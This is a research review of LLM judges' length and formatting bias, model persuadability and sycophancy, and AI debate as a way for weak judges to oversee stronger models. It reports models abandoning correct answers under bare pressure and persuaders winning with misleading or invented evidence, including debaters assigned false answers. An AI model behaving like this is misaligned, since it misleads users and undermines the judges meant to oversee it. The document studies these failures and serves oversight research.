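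Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This doesn't show whether they preferred its length or its content, but it does show that Claude and GPT-4o choose longer answers when the extra text is useful, so their low scores on the first test look like good judgment. The argument that longer answers are more informative is a weaker defence of the other three judges, because the extra text in the first test contained no new facts. But elaboration can still help a reader understand, and a model wrote all the expansions.

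None of the prompting and voting methods that Soumik tried reduced the bias in every model. Formatting had a larger effect than length. When the content was identical, four of the five judges strongly preferred text with headings and lists to plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Long answers often have more formatting, so part of the apparent preference for length in ordinary comparisons may be a preference for formatting.

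These five judges date from 2024 and 2025. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including newer models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The paper describes length bias as small, but limits this claim to the one set of instructions it used.

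This result is hard to reconcile with the others. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.001 and 0.003, yet they had the two highest bias scores in Soumik's test. The human votes on MT-Bench favour longer answers, and these judges matched the votes in 79% to 85% of cases where the voter had a preference, so they should normally show some correlation too. The near-zero values may therefore come from the way Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation. Even a reliable zero would not rule out a bias towards length, because a judge that likes padding but dislikes the errors in long answers could also produce it.

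### The newest judges penalise padding

The most recent test, in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), is also the most informative because it pads each answer in turn. It used 500 questions about mathematics and science, each with two correct answers of similar length, one clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4 Turbo padded one of the two with relevant but redundant phrases. For example, the padded version of one clear solution included "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost". The prompt told the judges not to let length influence them. The table shows how often each judge chose the clearer answer.

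| Judge | Neither padded | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured whichever answer was padded. The five judges from 2026 favoured the unpadded answer, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 85% when the better answer was padded. Repeating a prompt unchanged altered at most 3% of verdicts on these questions, so inconsistency between runs explains little of this drop.

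Earlier tests of this kind padded only the worse answer. The 2026 judges would have looked unbiased in such a test because they already rejected the worse answer nearly every time, so padding could hardly lower its chances further.

It is less clear that the new judges are making a mistake. Both answers to each question were correct, and the better one was better mainly because it was clearer. Padding the better answer made it less clear, so it may sometimes have deserved to lose. But the other answer was sometimes quite poor, like the explanation that ran "boom, you got the mag price". Nobody asked people to judge the padded pairs, so we can't tell how many of the changed verdicts were wrong. These judges did not reward redundant text, though they may have penalised it too much.

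The change since Soumik's test may also be partly due to differences in design. His expansions elaborated on the answer, while the ones here only repeated it, and his judges could declare a tie. GPT-4o was the only judge in both tests, and it was nearly neutral in both.

New judges differ in how they respond to padding. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer without writing any text and cost far less to run. The models' median accuracy fell only from 99% to 94% when the better answer was padded. One model, Clef Flash, favoured padding, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Padding the better answer also shifted the probability by more than 10 percentage points in 21% of the cases where the verdict stayed the same. Padding would therefore affect the results of a developer who uses these probabilities as scores, even where no verdict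 changes.

### When both sides write more

The studies so far compare a longer answer with a shorter one. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested the effect of giving both sides more words. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally, and another argued forcefully for a false one. A third copy chose between them and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Both sides had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 in steps of 30. Agarwal and Khanna ran the test on five open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

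A judge that is wrong and confident is more dangerous than one that is wrong and unsure, so Agarwal and Khanna weight each verdict by the judge's confidence:

confident error = total confidence in wrong verdicts / total confidence in all verdicts

They call this the confidence-weighted persuasion override rate. The confidence in a verdict is the judge's own rating, divided by 5, times the larger of the two probabilities it assigns to "Answer A" and "Answer B". A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74. Suppose a judge decides four cases, three correctly with a confidence of 0.5 and one wrongly with a confidence of 0.9. Its plain error rate is 25%, but its confidence-weighted rate is 37.5%, because the wrong verdict accounts for 0.9 of the total confidence of 2.4. If the judge were equally confident in every case, the two rates would be the same, so the measure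 doesn't detect a judge that is equally overconfident about everything.

Most of the models had their lowest confident error at limits of 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, the error rose again in Mistral 7B, stayed fairly low and steady in Phi-4 14B, and rose mildly towards 300 words in the Llama and Granite models. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short answers lack the detail needed to recognise the truth, while long ones give the false side more room for emotional appeals.

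They did not test this explanation, and the design allows others. The false answers were emotional and the true ones neutral, so length and tone may have acted together. The same model also wrote and judged both answers, so a more capable judge had to assess false answers written by a more capable model. Because both sides always had the same length limit, the results don't show whether these judges favour the longer side. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) did vary the limits between debaters, and found that GPT-4 Turbo favoured longer arguments.

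## What changes a model's mind when someone argues with it?

In conversation, a model must often either keep or change an answer it has already given. Researchers simulate this by asking a question, replying to the model's answer with an argument or an objection, and asking again.

A model that often changes its answer could be gullible or open to correction, so researchers use questions with known answers and measure its responses to true and false claims separately. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) takes the share of wrong answers that change after a rebuttal and subtracts the share of right answers that do. A model that yields to false claims as readily as to true ones scores zero.

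The effect on accuracy also depends on how often the model was right in the first place. If a is the share of answers that were right, r the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and c the share of right answers that it gives up, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ac

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If it corrects half of its wrong answers but gives up one in eight of its right ones, it gains and loses 10 percentage points, so its accuracy stays the same.

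Political and moral questions usually have no agreed answer, so researchers measure how far the model's position moves on a scale from disagreement to agreement.

### Any argument, or a good one?

Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, asked four models about the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire on social and economic views. GPT-4 wrote an argument supporting each statement and another opposing it. Each model gave its opinion on a statement, read one of the arguments and answered again. The table shows the models' average positions over ten runs, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

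| Model | First answer | After an opposing argument | After a supporting argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | −1.09 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.39 | −0.53 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.29 | −0.62 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | −0.30 | −0.54 | 0.46 |

The average answer moved in the direction of the argument in every case except DeepSeek-R1's after supporting arguments. Individual answers were much less consistent. After opposing arguments, Mistral's answers moved by an average of 1.43 points regardless of direction, but its average position fell by only 0.24. On these figures, about two fifths of the movement was towards the statement that the argument opposed. An experimenter who measured only the size of the shifts would wrongly count this instability as persuasion.

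Kaur then repeated the experiments with an IBM collection of 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, in which each argument has a quality score based on human ratings. Kaur reports in the preprint that an argument's strength influenced how often models moved in its direction, but gives no figures for this effect. The experiment therefore shows that adding an argument changes models' answers, but not how much more a better argument would change them. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) also found that one-sided arguments alone could steer a model's answer to a divisive question.

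*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) provides a more useful comparison. One model, the sender, argued for a controversial claim, and another, the receiver, rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The sender wrote either one message or three messages with questions from the receiver in between. The table shows how much the receiver's support rose when the sender was a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and when it was the far more capable DeepSeek-R1.

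| Receiver | Small sender, one message | Small sender, three messages | DeepSeek-R1, one message | DeepSeek-R1, three messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.81 |

Mistral responded mostly to the presence of an argument. One message from the small sender raised its support by 1.21 points, and replacing that sender with DeepSeek-R1 added only 0.27. Llama's support did not change after one message from the small sender.

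Two further messages had more effect on all three receivers when they came from DeepSeek-R1 than when they came from the small sender. Llama's support rose by another 1.04 points with DeepSeek-R1, compared with 0.22 with the small sender. A receiver that only counted messages would have responded equally to both. However, the sender's ability is an imperfect measure of the strength of its arguments, because a capable model may also write more persuasively without having better reasons.

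### Do people find the updates reasonable?

Cheng and You also had 45 people assess conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B. The participants judged that Llama had moved in a reasonable direction in 77% of cases after the first message, 83% after the second and 85% after the third. Their average ratings for the size of the updates were between 4.8 and 5.1, on a scale where 7 meant very reasonable.

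This is evidence that a model can respond sensibly to arguments, but Llama was the hardest of the three receivers to persuade. Mistral moved more than six times as far as Llama after one message from DeepSeek-R1, and nobody assessed its updates. The study also didn't include deliberately weak arguments, so we don't know whether people would have objected to Llama moving just as far for a bad reason. The instructions asked whether the receiver updated as real people do, and people don't always weigh evidence correctly.

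### Better reasons or more of them?

Ju and colleagues compared quality and quantity directly by giving the persuader different instructions. For quality, they told it to use logically sound, well-structured arguments supported by evidence, and for quantity, to provide "numerous shallow but detailed arguments". Other instructions included repeating the key points in different words and using clear, memorable language. Each model played both persuader and listener on 1,919 false claims, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich).

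The table shows how often the listener gave the false answer. The GPT-4o figures are approximate averages over four subject areas.

| Instruction to the persuader | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Falcon-3-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 44% | 68% | 19% |
| Argument quality | 32% | 41% | 65% | 17% |
| Argument quantity | 24% | 48% | 70% | 17% |
| Repetition | 26% | 55% | 73% | 23% |
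| Clear, memorable language | 41% | 53% | 76% | 30% |

Telling the persuader to focus on the quality of its arguments worked better on Llama than telling it to focus on quantity. Quantity worked better on Qwen and Falcon, and there was almost no difference on GPT-4o. Telling the persuader to use clear and memorable language worked better than either on every model, although that instruction also allowed it to repeat its message.

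It is unclear whether length affected these results. Both instructions asked for a long paragraph, and Ju and colleagues don't report how long the messages were.

The instructions may also have changed the arguments less than you would expect from their names. GPT-4o classified 71% of Llama's messages as relying on argument quality even when Llama received no instruction. Every claim was false, so the instruction to argue well could only produce arguments that looked strong but used invented or misleading evidence. A listener that judged argument strength correctly should have rejected nearly all of them.

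Some successful messages contained no relevant evidence. For example, GPT-4o had to argue that the official language of the Royal Society of British Artists was Thai. Its quantity message listed benefits of using Thai, such as new members from Southeast Asia and sponsorship from Thai companies. None of these is a reason to think the society had adopted Thai, but the listener accepted the claim. An appeal to invented academic authorities failed for the same claim.

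In a related test where the models also tried to persuade one another, they succeeded less often when the listener had to answer a reworded version of the question. Some listeners may therefore have repeated a phrase from the message without adopting the claim more generally.

Rewarding a persuader for success does not necessarily teach it to give better reasons. Ju and colleagues then trained the three open models on pairs of their own messages, one that had succeeded and one that had failed. After training, all three relied on argument quality slightly less often when given no instructions. In Llama, the number of messages that relied on it fell from 1,357 to 1,295.

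### Persuading a legal judge

In law, a judge should be open to persuasion but should not simply side with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested language models against this standard with 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so experts disagreed about the answer. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. Twenty AI judges, many of them the same model set to different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side.

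Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. An advocate that wins more than half the time must therefore owe its success to its arguments and not to having the better side. They define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates as

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate wins and n is the number of cases. The value is 0 if they win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. Averaged over all pairs, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means that the more successful advocate won 58% to 70% of cases, depending on the judge.

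A judge can score low because it relies on its own view of the case or because it can't tell good arguments from bad ones. To distinguish the two, Suttle and Lillis had the judges decide each case without arguments and then read an argument GPT-5.1 had written for the other side. They gave the argument either in a new prompt or as a reply to the judge's first answer.

| Judge | Changed its decision, new prompt | Changed its decision, after seeing its own answer | Better advocate won, most unequal pair | Decision changed when the parties' order was reversed |
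|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% | 72% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% | 73% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% | 76% | 23% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 76% | 59% | 90% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 93% | 69% | 82% | 26% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% | 63% | 58% |

A single argument usually changed GPT-5-nano's decision, and so did reversing the order of the parties. It apparently couldn't distinguish the better argument, although it looks like the most independent judge in the table when there are two advocates. GPT-5.1 resisted arguments from one advocate as well as from two, which suggests its decisions reflected its own assessment of the case.

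The Claude models were much more likely to change their decision when the prompt included their first answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 55% of cases, compared with 11% when it read the same kind of argument in a new prompt without that answer. A model's first answer is not evidence against itself, so neither the strength of the arguments nor their volume explains the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The effect was absent or reversed in the GPT models and the large open ones, so it may not appear in other conversations.

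### What made the legal arguments persuasive?

More arguments did not consistently help an advocate. The side with more arguments won between 43% and 59% of cases. The effect was statistically significant for eight judges, five of which favoured more arguments and three fewer. Because of the 300-word limit, an advocate with more arguments also had fewer words for each. The argument counts are uncertain, since two research assistants agreed on the number in only one of 50 submissions.

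The type of argument had a larger apparent effect. Where a submission that relied on a law's wording had an even chance of winning, one that relied mainly on the law's purpose had about a 39% chance. Opening with a precedent, an earlier court decision, was associated with more wins than opening with the law's wording. These associations may not be causal, because advocates probably appeal to a law's purpose when its wording is against them and cite a precedent when a good one exists.

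Seven judges also significantly favoured one party because of the order in which the parties appeared. Five preferred the second party and two the first. Mistral Small showed the largest effect, choosing the second party 65% of the time. Reversing the order changed individual decisions even in judges with no overall preference for either position, usually more often than their decisions varied when they were given no arguments.

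The judges responded at least partly to legal content. When Suttle and Lillis gave one of two copies of an advocate a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy beat the other in all eight comparisons, winning 51% to 68% of the time. Most of these differences were too small to be individually significant.

It is less clear whether the advocates that won had the stronger arguments. Two law graduates each preferred GPT-5.1's arguments most often, as the judges did. The judges found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their preferences aren't a precise standard for argument strength either.

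### Objections without reasons

A user who writes "Are you sure?" gives no reason, but the objection may still be evidence that the answer is wrong if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. When an experimenter objects to every answer, the objection no longer provides this evidence. Any change in the model's answer must then come from its tendency to agree or from reconsidering the question.

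In *Challenging the Evaluator*, models were less likely to change an answer after a casual rebuttal if the answer had been right. Successful rebuttals also contained better reasoning on average. But the most effective style was casual assertiveness, which changed 84.5% of answers, including right ones, so a confident tone could succeed without a strong argument.

SYCON Bench (Hong et al., 2025) isolates the effect of repetition more cleanly. In its debate setting, the model defends an assigned position while the user repeats a general disagreement word for word for five rounds. The benchmark records the round in which the model first gives up its position and how often it changes sides. As *FIGS* (2026) notes, the user never gives a good reason to change, so a model that ignored every argument would get a perfect score.

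*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice questions three models could reliably answer, wrong opinions changed more answers when given over several rounds than in one. Some extra influence may be justified, because a user who persists after hearing the model's explanation might know something the model doesn't.

Later messages in a conversation can contain new arguments, so longer conversations don't necessarily test repetition. *SPINE* (2026) runs for up to 25 turns and writes each challenge in response to the model's last reply. A model that gives in on the twentieth turn may be responding to a better argument, not just to more pressure. The length of each rebuttal can also have an effect, which is why *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) keeps every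 rebuttal between 150 and 200 words.

The replies can also be hard to score. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), some objections claimed that the model's friends disagreed with it, and models replied that they had no friends. The first round of grading counted such replies as abandoning the answer. A second round of grading showed that 50% to 99% of the apparent abandonments, depending on the model, only rejected an assumption in the objection.

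A challenge without reasons can improve a model's accuracy if the model has enough tokens to check its work. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged the answers of four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. When Qwen3-4B's replies were limited to 96 tokens, its accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points. The objection contained no new evidence, so the gain must have come from the model's own reasoning. A test that allows only short replies could therefore make a model look more sycophantic than it would be in ordinary use.

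### Training models to resist and to listen

Training a model never to change its mind would be an easy way to make it resist bad arguments, but it would then reject corrections too. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested models in dialogues where a persuader argued over several turns either for a wrong answer or for the correction of a mistake. When the persuader kept arguing for wrong answers, GPT-4o answered only 27% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge and reasoning.

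Tan and colleagues propose a remedy called Holistic DPO. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies and makes the preferred reply more likely. The training data includes both misleading arguments that the model should resist and corrections that it should accept. In tests about safety, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy under misleading persuasion from 4% to 77%. The researchers report that it also made models more receptive to corrections, and that neither prompting nor training only on resistance achieved both.

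Training a model on examples where the persuader's conclusion is true and examples where it is false makes the model more useful, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to judge arguments. The model could succeed by checking the conclusion against what it already knows and ignoring the reasons. To test for that, researchers would need to include strong arguments for false conclusions and weak arguments for true ones, then measure whether the model's confidence changes more after the strong ones.

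## Does debate help a model judge find the truth?

A model that hears from only one persuader sees only the evidence that persuader chose to present. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to present the rest. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The version that researchers test most often has four steps:

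1. A question has two possible answers, and two equally capable models each get one to defend.
2. Both write an opening argument without seeing the other's.
3. In each later round, both read everything written so far and write another argument, in which they can attack the other side's claims.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, usually three, the judge reads the transcript and picks an answer.

Proponents of debate hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who could not have answered the question alone can still pick the right side. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) express this hope in terms of game theory. They hope that whenever neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone, both would be telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Both debaters can't tell the truth when researchers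 assign them opposite answers, because one of them has to defend a false answer. Such experiments test the weaker claim that debate makes the judge more likely to pick the true answer.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends one answer and the judge questions it between arguments. They run consultancy once with the consultant defending the true answer and once with it defending the false one, so a judge that always sides with the consultant is right half the time.

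### Debates about a story the judge can't read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues describe an early test in which language models argued both sides. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. The judge saw only a question about the story, two answers and the transcript. A program marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched the story, so the debater defending the wrong answer could not invent passages without the judge noticing. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer.

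| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate recovered more than half of the accuracy the judge lost by not seeing the story.

Both protocols allowed at most 900 words over three rounds, since each of the two debaters could write up to 150 words per argument and the single consultant up to 300. Khan and colleagues had no such limit in their early experiments with people, so debate might have outperformed consultation simply because two models write more than one. Debate still did better after they equalised the length.

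Much of the benefit came from the verified quotations. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue in their own words, and least accurate when they could only argue. Arguing in their own words evidently helped the false side more than the true one. Human judges' mistakes also mostly concerned evidence. In 67% of their wrong verdicts after debates, the debater with the true answer had chosen its quotations poorly. In 74% of those after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who had a reason to hide it.

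### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

A developer who trains debaters to win will make them more persuasive, which could help the false side as much as the true one. To find out, Khan and colleagues made debaters of varying skill. In their main method, best-of-N, a model writes N versions of an argument and a second model picks the most persuasive. They then held a tournament between 20 debaters and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the predicted chance that the first one wins is

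1 / [1 + 10^((E₂−E₁)/400)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model in another form, with γ = 10^(E/400). Each debater also received separate ratings for arguing the true answer and for arguing the false one. When a model debates a copy of itself, the difference between those two ratings determines how often the judge picks the true answer. A 100-point advantage for the true side would make the judge right 64% of the time, and a 200-point advantage 76% of the time.

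All the debaters wrote under the same word limits. The advantage of arguing for the true answer grew with a debater's overall rating, and judges were more accurate after debates between better debaters. In consultancy, however, selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants with false answers more than those with true ones, so the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that the developers' training had already made the models good at defending true answers, which left more room for improvement at defending false ones. With no opponent to expose the flaws in the stronger arguments for false answers, the judge accepted more of those answers.

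### The 300-word debaters

Khan and colleagues set the word limits because of a problem they met while improving their debaters. They had tried having a second model criticise each argument before the debater rewrote it. The rewritten arguments won more often, but they were also much longer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the arguments had improved.

Khan and colleagues held a small tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The six debaters were Claude 2.1 and GPT-4 Turbo, each instructed to write 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Debaters' ratings rose with the length of their arguments, and Khan and colleagues concluded that model judges favour longer arguments even when they are of lower quality.

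The ratings alone don't support the second half of that conclusion. A debater with 300 words can include more quotations from the story than one with 100, and a judge who can't read the story should give weight to those quotations. Researchers have tested length bias outside debate by padding text without adding content, but nobody did that here. The judgment that the longer arguments were worse rests on the researchers' reading of transcripts. The tournament does show that a debater can win more often by writing more, which was reason enough to control length.

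For the main experiments, Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100-word arguments and rejected any shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They generated three drafts for each argument they needed and truncated the long ones if too few met the limits. For consultants, the target was 200 words and the limits were 140 and 300. The judge read every debate twice, with the answers' positions swapped, because it tended to favour one position.

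Under these rules, one argument could still be twice as long as its rival, but the remaining differences in length don't seem to have determined the results. GPT-4 Turbo, the most persuasive model, kept its arguments close to 100 words. Debaters that rewrote their arguments after criticism tended to use more words but were less persuasive than those that used best-of-N.

Equal limits can also hide legitimate volume. Suppose again that ten equally strong considerations bear on a question, each with a Bayes factor of 1.5, and that seven favour the claim. If the debaters can present everything they have, the judge sees seven against three and should move from 50% to 84%. If each can present only three, the judge sees three against three and should stay at 50%, since either side could have been the one with more to say. The true side has an advantage only if its best three considerations are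 stronger than its opponent's. A debate with equal limits is therefore a better test of whether a judge responds to strength, but it can leave out evidence that a good judge would have used.

### Questions with nothing hidden

In the story experiment, the judge got all its evidence from the debaters. More capable AI systems may instead have the same information as their judges but reason about it better. Khan and colleagues had little success with debate in that situation. When the debaters and judge were the same model with the same information, debate beat the best of several simpler methods on only one of ten benchmarks.

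Kenton and colleagues tested debate more broadly, with nine sets of questions. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every type of question, but its advantage over a judge that answered alone depended on the type.

| Type of question | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| About an article hidden from the judge | More accurate, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B |
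| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden | More accurate with GPT-3.5, no clear difference with Gemini 1.0 Pro, less accurate with Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| About images that the judge could see | No clear difference |

Even on questions about the hidden articles, judges did better when they could read the article themselves. Kenton and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was much smaller than in the story experiment, and there was hardly any trend on questions where nothing was hidden.

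They followed Khan and colleagues' protocol where they could, but they didn't vary the length of the arguments in their main analysis. So we can't tell from the results whether differences in length affected any verdicts.

Consultancy is an easy protocol to beat when the consultant has to defend a false answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also looked at cases where the consultant defended its own answer. The consultant was right on 88% of the questions about hidden articles, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those about images. A judge that always agreed with the consultant would have had the same accuracies without assessing any arguments. The real judges came close to doing this, and were about equally convinced by the consultant whether it was right or wrong.

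When an opponent argued for the other answer, judges rejected the model's wrong choices much more often, although they also rejected somewhat more of its right ones. On the hidden articles, overall accuracy was higher with the consultant, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred that protocol, even though the judge noticed fewer errors under it.

### One good criticism

More recent work no longer assigns debaters an answer to defend. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model, the proposer, write a solution and argue for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, which could see everything the debaters saw, then judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120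 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

The measure is macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by approving everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

2 × right verdicts / (2 × right verdicts + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all has an accuracy of 74%. Its F1 is 85% for "correct" and zero for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 43%.

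| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

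With a simpler prompt, the third gain was 7.3 points. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected hardly any more of the right ones.

Debates were longer than consultancies because they had two speakers in each round instead of one, but two other results suggest that the extra text was not what helped. The judges did about as well when Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches and left only the solution and the critic's first response, so a single good criticism was enough. And in the two pairs without a gain, the judges had also read a critic's speeches.

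Elasky and colleagues propose that the critic helps under two conditions. It must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what it says. A useful critic might name an input on which a program fails, which the judge can then work through. In the two pairs without a gain, the critics were no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less for themselves once a critic had spoken, and summarised its disagreement as if it were a witness's opinion. Kawada and Kellis similarly found that models adopted puzzle answers they could have rejected by checking them.

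With only five pairs, we can't be sure that these two conditions matter separately. Both failed in the same two pairs, and the pairs where debate helped were also the most capable.

The earlier studies also found little benefit from longer debates. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant difference between one round and three. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds, and their model judges did best after one or two. GPT-4 Turbo stayed accurate with more rounds, but GPT-3.5 became significantly less accurate. Both sides get equal space in each additional round, so the decline doesn't come from favoring the longer side. A weak judge apparently loses track of the better argument as the debate gets longer.

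### What did the judge think beforehand?

A judge's accuracy after a debate partly depends on how well it could answer beforehand. One way to correct for this is to compare judges who see a debate with judges who answer alone. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, instead had the same judge answer before and after the debate, which also shows whether judges correct mistakes or abandon right answers.

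The debates concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Someone who thinks these aircraft never existed will probably also think that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. In the debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended this false claim about the policy, and another defended the true claim that the policy restricted an existing market. Each side had three turns and was told to stay within 100 words per turn, so their speeches should have been about equally long.

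| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate improved people's accuracy, but consultancy did not. Of the two model judges, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to become less accurate, although its decline could be chance (p = 0.068). Claude was still more accurate after debate than people were (78.9% against 57.6%), so without the answers from before the debate, it would have looked as if debate worked better for Claude. In most other settings with model judges, Carro and colleagues found no gain comparable to the one in people.

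The contrast between people and models is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 gained only 5.6 points, but it had little room to improve. Its errors fell by 37%, compared with 28% for people. In log-odds, accuracy rose by 0.52 for GPT-5.2 and by 0.66 for people. The results do show that the effect of debate varies between model judges, so a developer can't assume it is positive.

Carro and colleagues also asked some people about a related topic that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers present as evidence that the benefit carries over, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

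Adding judges did not help the models either. When identical model judges discussed the case, minorities with the right answer abandoned it more often than minorities with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the judges who were right had been more confident. In groups of different models, the pattern reversed. Among people, a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

### Covid claims and strong opinions

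People had little reason to care about the aircraft question, and debate may work differently when judges already hold a strong opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who agreed with the scientific consensus on Covid-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. Participants judged specific claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after a discussion with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The models had relevant scientific sources to cite.

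Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates but changed little after consultancies, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among those who accepted the consensus, final accuracy was 15 points higher after debates than after consultancies. Among sceptics, who improved under both protocols, the difference was 5 points and not statistically significant.

The reported changes of mind show where the advantage came from. This table gives them as a share of all sessions with people who accepted the consensus.

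| Change of answer | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | about 15% | about 15% |
| Right to wrong | 8.6% | 22.9% |

Debate did better than consultancy because it led far fewer people to abandon a right answer. It corrected no more mistakes. When people in this group started with the right answer and a consultant argued against it, they ended up with the wrong one about 60% of the time. Having an opponent defend the truth apparently helps people keep a correct belief more than it helps them fix a mistaken one.

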